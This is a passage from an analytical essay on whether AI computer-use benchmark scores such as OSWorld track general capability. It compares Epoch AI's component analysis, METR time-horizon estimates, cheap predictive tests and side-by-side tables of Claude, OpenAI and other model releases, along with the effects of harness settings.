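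Both desktop benchmarks are on the same side, next to two other agent benchmarks. Models that did better than expected on one of these four tended to do better than expected on the others. This is the most direct statistical evidence that computer-use scores reflect something besides general capability.

OSWorld also has a fairly small weight on the first component. It is not among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of that component, and the smallest weight among those 12 is 0.19, so OSWorld's weight is at most 0.19. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 0.30. OSWorld therefore seems more loosely tied to general capability than coding is. But the first component is so much larger than the second that it may still account for more of the differences in OSWorld scores.

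The five models with the highest values on the second component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini. The component would look much the same whether it described a skill or the habits of one company whose models happened to be good at agent tasks and comparatively weak in mathematics and vision.

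The second component may not be real. Epoch AI compared the size of each component with those found in random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. For a Claude model without an OSWorld score, those were probably other Claude models, which might exaggerate the contrast between companies. Differences between the companies' harnesses could exaggerate it further.

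The first component's share of the variance depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90% for 19 models on five older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Two benchmarks can correlate weakly even when one component is dominant. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, is only 0.04.

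### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for the large first component. Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so improves the model at everything, including computer use. Under the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of the abilities.

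Correlations can look the same whether or not training for one skill improves another. For example, three companies might spend one, two and four units on coding training and the same amounts on interface training. If neither kind of training helps the other and each score is proportional to the spending behind it, the companies' models will rank in the same order on both benchmarks, the correlation will be 1, and principal component analysis will find a single component that accounts for all the variance. The correlation would fall below 1 only if a company changed how it divided its money between the two.

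The second component may reflect such a difference in spending. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and that its models, without extra investment, were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right given the component's borderline significance. This evidence counts against the strictest deep reading, in which only one general ability and noise affect the scores. A milder version, with one strong general ability and some specialisation, fits the data just as well.

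Epoch AI thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised data and practice environments would be stronger evidence for the contingent world. Companies would have little reason to pay for separate environments if general training produced the same result. But this evidence is not decisive either, because practice in one environment may improve performance in others. For example, a model that practises filling in insurance forms might learn to notice when any click has failed.

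A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed the general component, the deep explanation would gain support. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks also attract attention when the leading models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly objects that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the models of the day partly determine which benchmarks people build and use.

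### A model with four abilities

In August 2026 researchers published an extension of the ECI that gives each model four abilities in place of one. The expected score, leaving aside an allowance for lucky guesses, is

σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θ values are the model's four abilities, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and each a is a positive loading that measures how much the benchmark depends on one of those abilities. A strong ability can compensate for a weak one because the equation adds them.

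The researchers fitted the model before deciding what the four abilities were, then named each axis for the benchmarks that depended on it most purely. The four axes were fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The agentic axis was named for three benchmarks of long tasks: GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro.

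The separate agentic axis is weak evidence for a separate computer-use ability. OSWorld is in the data, but it is not one of the three benchmarks that the researchers use to characterise the axis, and they do not discuss its loadings. SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark, so if OSWorld also loaded mainly on this axis, that would suggest that computer use and long coding tasks improve together. In Epoch AI's principal component analysis, however, SWE-bench Verified is among the main parts of the general component, while OSWorld is among the main parts of the second.

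The four axes also depend on assumptions, because only 6% of the table contains a score. Without extra information, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes that explained the data about equally well. The researchers therefore added two priors, which are assumptions built into the fit in advance. One required groups of human experts to be at least as good as less expert groups on every ability, and the other weakly favoured improvement from one release in a model family to the next. The runs converged on the same axes only with both priors, and even then four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

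The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis version, perhaps partly because the table includes people as well as AI models. People find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. Some of the four axes may therefore mainly separate people from AI models, which would make them less useful for predicting whether two AI models of equal general ability will differ at computer use.

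### Predicting agent scores from ordinary tests

Agent benchmarks are harder to run than ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning because they need virtual machines or other complicated software. Two groups have examined how well scores on the ordinary tests predict scores on agent benchmarks, and their results were nearly opposite.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that base models' scores on tests of knowledge (MMLU), coding (EvalPlus) and school mathematics (GSM8K) correlated weakly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Base models have finished their general training but not the later training that turns them into assistants. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 were spread over 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

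The narrow range of MMLU scores explains some of this. The models also took the general tests before post-training and SWE-bench Verified after it, so differences in agent training between companies could easily produce a 30-point spread. That would fit the contingent explanation. Qin and colleagues built a test for base models by turning records of successful agent work into multiple-choice and completion questions, such as choosing the next step in fixing a bug. They report that it predicts later agent performance better than the general tests do.

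Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found that cheap tests can predict agent scores if researchers choose the questions carefully. They took about 60,000 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' results followed their ranking on an agent benchmark, and how much information the question gave about the models' overall pattern of scores. They selected 100 questions for each agent benchmark and fitted an equation that predicted a model's score from its answers. To test this method, they left out one of their 14 models, repeated the selection and fitting with the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

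| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 points | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in software | 2.1 points | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes faults described partly with images | 2.2 points | 0.89 |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that expose faults | 5.1 points | 0.89 |
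| Average | | 3.8 points | 0.81 |

The average rank correlation of 0.81 is impressive because all 14 models came out in 2025 or the first half of 2026, so release dates can't explain much of it. However, many of the models had close relatives in the set, which made the test easier. For example, when Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.6, they still had Opus 4.5 among the 13 models they used for the prediction.

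The chosen questions also show that one test can predict another without measuring the same skill. SWE-bench Verified is a text-only coding benchmark, but 65 of the 100 questions that PACE selected for it test visual understanding. Song and colleagues say these questions separated the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the models could already handle direct tests of code editing. Visual puzzles probably predict coding scores because the stronger companies' models do better at both. Practice at visual puzzles is unlikely to make a model much better at repairing software.

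The two studies disagree less than their correlations suggest, because their methods differed. Qin and colleagues tested models before agent training, using whole benchmarks on which strong models score almost the same. Song and colleagues tested finished models and kept only the questions that distinguished between them. A finished model's scores on general tests can apparently reflect much of what determines its agent score, including some effects of its later training.

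Neither study included a benchmark in which the agent operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard. PACE could be extended to OSWorld 2.0, where models' scores still differ enough to predict. Song and colleagues warn, though, that prediction errors may grow for a model trained very differently from the ones used to choose the questions, as a model trained mainly to operate interfaces would be. If such a model scored far above its prediction, that would suggest interface training had raised its computer-use score above its general level.

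## Computer-use scores and general capability over time

Release date inflates correlations across models of different ages, but it can also show whether computer use has kept pace with other abilities. This comparison needs a common unit, because five points on OSWorld and five points on a mathematics test do not represent the same amount of progress. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses the time people need to do the same tasks.

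### Time horizons in different fields

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The original measurements came from software and research tasks. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

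In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can complete by how long they take a person, on nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores. On software, science questions and mathematics contests, the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter, so the best agents could complete only tasks that take a person a minute or two. These horizons were growing at a similar rate, though, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other domains.

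The ratio and the two-year lag are two measures of the same gap. A horizon 50 times shorter is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings behind. At four months per doubling, catching up to where the other fields stood would take about 23 months.

METR suggested that poor tools for clicking might explain the gap, since the OSWorld paper had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also had short time horizons on WebArena, where they can work from the text structure of a web page and precise clicking matters much less.

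### How a single percentage becomes a horizon

METR's model uses the same logistic curve σ as the ECI. For a task that takes people time t, the chance of success is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where h is the agent's horizon and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At β = 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or 1.8, so an agent with a two-minute horizon would complete about 35% of four-minute tasks.

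Researchers can estimate both an agent's horizon, h, and the slope, β, if they have its separate scores on short and long tasks. OSWorld's public leaderboard gave only one overall percentage per agent, which isn't enough to estimate both. METR therefore assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon that made the predicted average match the actual score.

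Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks lasting 30 seconds, two minutes and eight minutes, and an agent scores 40%. A two-minute horizon would predict success rates of 77%, 50% and 23%, which average 50%, so the agent's horizon must be shorter. A one-minute horizon predicts an average of 38%, which is slightly too low. The horizon that matches the agent's score is about 68 seconds.

METR checked this shortcut on benchmarks with more detailed results. On its own software tasks, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and always within a factor of two. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. There it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini from the model's high overall score.

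METR called its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain because it could not make the same check. It had no scores by task length, and no second benchmark of the same kind from which to estimate the slope. The human times were also approximate. METR calculated them by dividing the lengths of demonstrations in the original OSWorld study by the human success rate of 0.7236. METR listed getting task-level results for OSWorld and three other benchmarks first among its possible follow-up experiments.

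### Whether the gap has closed

In mid-2025, Epoch AI put the best OSWorld score at 42.5% and expected it to pass 85% by the end of the year. That forecast was about half a year early. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the end of 2025, scored 66.3%. Anthropic's models passed 85% in mid-2026, with help from a revised harness. By August, Claude Fable 5 had 86.0% on the official leaderboard, and Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%.

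Time horizons on software tasks also grew quickly. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the longest at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR used new, harder tasks because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older set.

METR has not updated its computer-use estimate in the same way. In May 2026, its time-horizon page still referred readers to the 2025 comparison for other fields. OSWorld scores allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI gives the median human time on OSWorld as about 112 seconds, which METR's correction for human failures raises to 155 seconds. If every task took 155 seconds and the slope were 0.6, Claude Sonnet 4's 43.9% in mid-2025 would correspond to a time horizon of two minutes, in line with METR's estimate, and Fable 5's 86% would correspond to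 21 minutes.

Fable 5 came out in June 2026, five months before METR's report. If the longest software horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 10 hours in June. The table compares this with rough estimates of OSWorld horizons under different assumptions.

| Assumption | OSWorld horizon at 86% | Software horizon is longer by |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.6, all tasks valid | 21 minutes | 29 times |
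| Slope 0.6, one task in ten impossible to pass | 89 minutes | 7 times |
| Slope 1.0, all tasks valid | 9 minutes | 66 times |
| Slope 0.3, all tasks valid | 171 minutes | 4 times |

The gap has probably narrowed since 2025 but is unlikely to have closed. The estimates vary widely because 86% is far above 50%, so each one extrapolates from tasks of a few minutes to much longer ones. OSWorld 2.0 avoids much of that problem because its workflows are longer. Claude Fable 5.1's strict score there is 41.7%, on tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. By the same method, that score implies a horizon of roughly 65 minutes, about 1/25 of 27 hours.

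Growth in the OSWorld horizon may also exaggerate how much the agents improved. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer tasks follow the same pattern, the rise from two to 21 minutes was comparatively easy, and the remaining gap is larger than the ratio suggests.

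Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human completion times behind METR's software estimates. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the rough method above, the OSWorld horizon doubled about every four months between Sonnet 4 and Fable 5, which is close to the average for software since March 2025.

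### Successive Claude and OpenAI releases

Individual companies' scores can jump even when the trend in the best score is smooth. The table shows OSWorld-Verified scores and ECI values for successive releases. The ECI values come from Epoch AI's trend data and model pages, including *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.1*, and from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

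| Model | Release | ECI | OSWorld-Verified | Score after a change of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | – | 43.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 148 | 61.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 152 | 66.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 72.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | – | 85.0% |
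| Claude Fable 5.1 | By autumn 2026 | 164 | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 23.0% | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 155 | 47.3% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | – | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | 75.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | – | 78.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 162 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – | – |

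Differences of a point or two in ECI mean little. Epoch AI gives o3 a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and values shift slightly when it refits the index. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scores 150.3 in the trend data and 151 on its own page. Epoch AI has also changed the index's statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes.

The Claude scores rose fairly evenly after a large first increase. From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview, each release in the table gained between five and seven points under the older settings. OpenAI's scores rose much less evenly. GPT-5.2 was eight ECI points above o3 and scored 24 points higher on OSWorld-Verified. Three months later, GPT-5.4 scored another 28 points higher.

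OpenAI was largely catching up with Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 61% with an ECI only one point above o3's, and Opus 4.5 was 19 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on OSWorld-Verified despite a lower ECI. Test settings probably account for part of these differences. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. OpenAI could evidently improve its computer-use scores without first making a large advance in general capability.

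### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* confirms both scores, 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4. The 27.7-point difference is about eight times its standard error, so the choice of tasks cannot explain it. Gains on the many other benchmarks on the launch page were very uneven.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop tasks from screenshots | 47.3% | 75.0% | 27.7 |
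| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 52.9% | 73.3% | 20.4 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information online | 65.8% | 82.7% | 16.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at the command line | 62.2% | 75.1% | 12.9 |
| GDPval | Professional tasks, judged against experts | 70.9% | 83.0% | 12.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 55.6% | 57.7% | 2.1 |
| WebArena-Verified | Work on websites | 65.4% | 67.3% | 1.9 |
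| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 79.5% | 81.2% | 1.7 |

OSWorld-Verified scores rose the most, but other benchmarks also had large gains. Comparing OSWorld-Verified with Terminal-Bench suggests a much smaller separation between computer use and coding than comparing it with SWE-bench Pro, which alone would suggest that the two had separated almost completely.

The ECI probably rose by about three points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at 155, and Tech Jack Solutions mentions an unconfirmed 158 that seems to refer to the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's long-run trend of 14 points a year also implies a rise of about three points in the 12 weeks between the two releases. When Epoch AI launched the index, METR's software horizon doubled with roughly every five ECI points, so three points would make it about 1.5 times as long. By the rough method used above, the OSWorld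 horizon quadrupled, from 2.3 minutes to nine.

Most of the OSWorld gain came before GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in between, first scored 64.7%. OpenAI later re-tested it with a new setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution, and it scored 74.0%. The 27.7 points therefore divide into three steps:

| Step | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | 17.4 |
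| Full-resolution screenshots for GPT-5.3-Codex | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 | 1.0 |

A third of the rise thus came from a higher image resolution setting, with no change to the model. Shrinking a screenshot leaves fewer pixels for each button and label, so a model may select the right button and still click in the wrong place. OpenAI reports that early users saw strong gains in click accuracy with the more detailed image settings. It does not give a full-resolution score for GPT-5.2. If that model had also gained nine points at full resolution, the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 at the same resolution would be about 18 points instead of 28.

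Better use of the command line may explain some of the 17.4-point rise in the first step, because GPT-5.3-Codex scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench. But an agent can do at most about 45% of OSWorld tasks largely with code. Success on those tasks would have to increase by 39 points to produce the whole rise, so some of it probably came from getting better at reading and operating the screen.

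The small gain on WebArena-Verified fits this explanation. Agents in that test could use the page's text structure as well as screenshots, which reduces the need to locate things by sight. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, a browser benchmark, using screenshots alone. The earlier score of 70.9% is for the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser, so the comparison is between a new model and an older product.

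OpenAI says what it designed GPT-5.4 to do, but little about how it trained the model. It calls GPT-5.4 its first general-purpose model with native computer use, designed both to write code that controls a browser and to issue mouse and keyboard commands in response to screenshots. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* reports that OpenAI had previously offered computer use only through ChatGPT's agent mode, which was unreliable and little used. OpenAI also put particular effort into spreadsheets, presentations and documents, which many OSWorld tasks involve.

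This makes it likely that OpenAI trained the model specifically to use interfaces, although it gives no details of the data or practice environments. The company attributes the jump to better general visual perception. Its measurements partly support this, since errors in reading documents fell by 22%, but the gain on MMMU-Pro was under two points. Targeted training and full-resolution screenshots seem to explain most of the jump better than a general advance of about three ECI points.

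### What a shared trend can show

Computer use and coding improved at similar rates, so computer use did not stall or fall steadily further behind. The rates could have differed, since in METR's comparison Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double its horizon, several times longer than agents on OSWorld. A forecaster in 2025 who expected computer use to keep improving about as fast as software work would have been roughly right.

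That forecast could prove correct even if neither ability transfers to the other. *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds that software horizons recently grew about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat the behaviour that succeeds. Developers can apply it separately to coding problems and desktop tasks. If they expanded both kinds of training at once, the two abilities would improve together even if Epoch AI's contingent explanation is correct.

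METR raises a related concern about which tasks become benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, which also makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. Researchers may also choose fields where they expect progress soon. Both would make growth rates look more similar across benchmarks than they are across all the work people do.

Changes in the speed of progress are more informative than the trends themselves. If general capability drives computer use, faster gains in general capability should lead to faster gains in computer use, perhaps after a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has been about twice as fast since October 2025. Claude's scores on OSWorld-Verified show no matching acceleration. The rough horizon method gives a doubling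 time of 3.6 months from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 months from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview. Allowing for a 90% ceiling on scores, both figures are about three months.

This is weak evidence against a close link because it rests on three models, assumes a slope, and treats equal changes in score as equal changes in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much, since a small change in score may hide a large advance, or the reverse. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex gained nine points from sharper screenshots, which made the agent much more capable to a user but did not change its reasoning or knowledge.

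## Models of the same generation compared side by side

Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes the effect of release date, which complicates both pooled correlations and trends. The harness still affects these comparisons, and the most extreme one depends heavily on it.

### Four models in early 2026

*Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) compares a new general model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with three rivals from late 2025.

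| Model | Maker | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 92.4% | 80.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 91.9% | 76.2% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 87.6% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 87.0% | 80.9% | 66.3% |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order on OSWorld-Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the Spearman rank correlation is −1. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 swap first and last place between the two. The coding ranking is closer to the computer-use ranking, with a correlation of 0.4.

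A broad index did not show such a gap. Aigazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading* lists both models at 73 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, and Opus 4.5 at 70. None of the tests the article names for the index involves operating a screen.

Moonshot measured the two lowest computer-use scores itself because it had found no public ones. A month later, OpenAI published a score of 47.3% for GPT-5.2 on the launch page for GPT-5.4. That score puts GPT-5.2 above Gemini 3 Pro and changes the correlations. The table shows the correlations calculated with each GPT-5.2 score for six of the benchmarks in Moonshot's comparison. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions, and GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

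| Benchmark compared with OSWorld-Verified | Correlation using Moonshot's 8.6% | Correlation using OpenAI's 47.3% |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | −0.2 | 0.4 |

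In both columns, the knowledge and vision tests have negative correlations, while the coding tests have positive ones. Epoch AI's second component similarly separated agent benchmarks from advanced mathematics and vision. The MMMU-Pro result is the most surprising because an agent has to read the screen, yet Opus 4.5 scored lowest of the four models on questions about images and highest on computer use.

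Four models are too few to establish any of these correlations. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated benchmarks would produce a correlation of −1 one time in 24, and of 0.8 or more one time in six. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would not reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

Some ranks also depend on tiny margins. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by one question out of 198, and Kimi K2.5 leads Opus 4.5 by one. Swapping the order within these pairs still leaves a correlation between −0.6 and −1. The coding correlation is more fragile. On SWE-bench Verified, three to five tasks out of 500 separate the models in each close pair, and swapping the order within both pairs would lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.

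### How much the setup lowered the two scores

OpenAI's score for GPT-5.2 is 38.7 points higher than Moonshot's score for the same model. That difference, about 140 tasks, is far too large to be sampling error. Using OpenAI's score instead of Moonshot's cuts Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5.2 from 57.7 points to 19.0, so two-thirds of the apparent gap came from differences in how the companies ran the test.

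According to an appendix to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot ran each model once with the same prompt and allowed 100 steps per task. At each step the model received the instruction, its own earlier thoughts and the last three screenshots. It had to reply with a thought, a description of its next action and code for pyautogui, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard.

These settings probably suited Kimi K2.5 better than its rivals. Moonshot took them from OpenCUA, a computer-use project it had run with the University of Hong Kong, so Kimi may well have been trained on a similar format. Its training data included screenshots of operating systems, and Moonshot had used reinforcement learning to train it to locate objects in images. For Opus 4.5, Moonshot used Anthropic's published score instead of testing the model in the unfamiliar harness.

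A format mismatch between model and harness can ruin a score even when the model interprets the task correctly. For example, if a model gives click positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the harness reads them as pixels, nearly every click will miss. GPT-5.2's score of 8.6% is about 31 tasks, and some of those may have required no clicking, since an agent that gives up on every task still passes the deliberately impossible ones.

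Moonshot doesn't explain the low scores. Its discussion compares Kimi K2.5 with Opus 4.5, an open Qwen model and OpenAI's Operator agent, but not with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot also doesn't break down how those two models failed, so missed clicks, badly formatted commands and poor planning are all possible causes.

Gemini 3 Pro's 20.7% is doubtful for the same reason. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 65.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model from the same generation. If Gemini 3 Pro could match that in a suitable harness, all the models except GPT-5.2 would score within about three points of each other. The rank correlation with GPQA Diamond across the four models would still be −0.8, because it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

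Using the same harness for every model keeps the software constant, but it favors models that happen to know the format. Letting each maker choose its harness better shows what a customer can get from the model, but some makers will put more work into their harness than others. Moonshot's table mixes the two approaches, so its extreme gaps are hard to interpret.

Part of the gap was probably real, since Opus 4.5's 19-point lead over OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 is about five times its standard error. If full-resolution screenshots had helped GPT-5.2 as much as they later helped GPT-5.3-Codex, the lead might still have been about 10 points.

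### o3 and Claude in July 2025

An earlier comparison is better designed because XLANG Lab ran all the models itself under the same conditions. Its official results from July 2025, as reproduced by Yutori, include o3 and two Claude models, all released between February and May 2025. Each ran as an end-to-end agent, with a single model both planning the work and issuing the clicks.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
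|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| computer-use-preview (specialised model from OpenAI) | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |

Ranking the models by general capability would have given a different order. o3's ECI was about six points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking. Opus 4.1 is a later model from Anthropic's more expensive line, so o3 very probably ranked above both Sonnet models too. Yet at 100 steps, o3 scored almost 13 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap of nearly four standard errors.

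The step limit affected the size of the gap but not the models' ranking. Both Claude models stopped improving after 50 steps, while o3 was still improving at 100. o3 may have needed the extra steps to recover from missed clicks, and a higher limit might have narrowed the gap further.

OpenAI's specialised model also beat o3 at every limit, so Anthropic being better at agents in general wouldn't fully explain o3's weakness. Moonshot cites 42.9% for a version of Operator built on o3, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's score. The test conditions may have differed, but o3's general ability evidently allowed a much higher score. o3 also did far better when a second model handled the clicking. Most likely, o3 could reason about the tasks but had little training in carrying them out on a screen.

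### Scores in mid-2026

By the summer of 2026, leading models from several companies scored above 70% on OSWorld-Verified. The table pairs these scores with the models' Intelligence Index values. The values for GPT-5.5, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 come from a June article by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the rest come from its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same values in both articles, so the index's scale probably didn't change between them.

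| Model | Maker | Intelligence Index | OSWorld-Verified | Source of computer-use score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | 86.0% | Official board |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | 83.4% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 55 | 78.7% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | 80.7% | Official board |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 51 | 75.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 | 72.6% | Google's comparison table |
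| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 44 | 75.2% | Official board |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 43 | 73.1% | Official board |

The rank correlation is 0.76. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about 4% of the time. This supports a link much more strongly than the February table did, but the result depends largely on Anthropic's two models, which rank first and second on both measures. The correlation among the other six models is 0.39.

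Muse Spark 1.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna all scored 51 on the general index, but their computer-use scores spanned eight points. MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 scored seven or eight points lower on the index but did about as well at computer use as the two OpenAI models.

Meta's model also shows why a coding score would be an unreliable guide to computer-use ability. On a separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 69 and places GPT-5.5 level with a model that scored 76. Muse Spark scored two points higher on OSWorld-Verified, but that is within the margin of error, so the two models were probably about equal at computer use despite a clear difference in coding.

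### Google's and Alibaba's high scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) shows the clearest remaining mismatch between computer-use scores and general capability. It reports that the model scored 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified, ahead of cheaper and mid-priced rivals that beat it on most coding and office work.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | GDPval-AA v2 rating | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
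| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.7% | 1421 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 1607 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.1% | 1349 | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 965 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.7% | 1584 | 72.6% |

Across these five models, OSWorld-Verified has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of the other two measures. But Google's three models rank in the same order on all three measures. Successive models from one company probably share more training data and testing methods than models from different companies do, so general improvement shows up more consistently in their scores.

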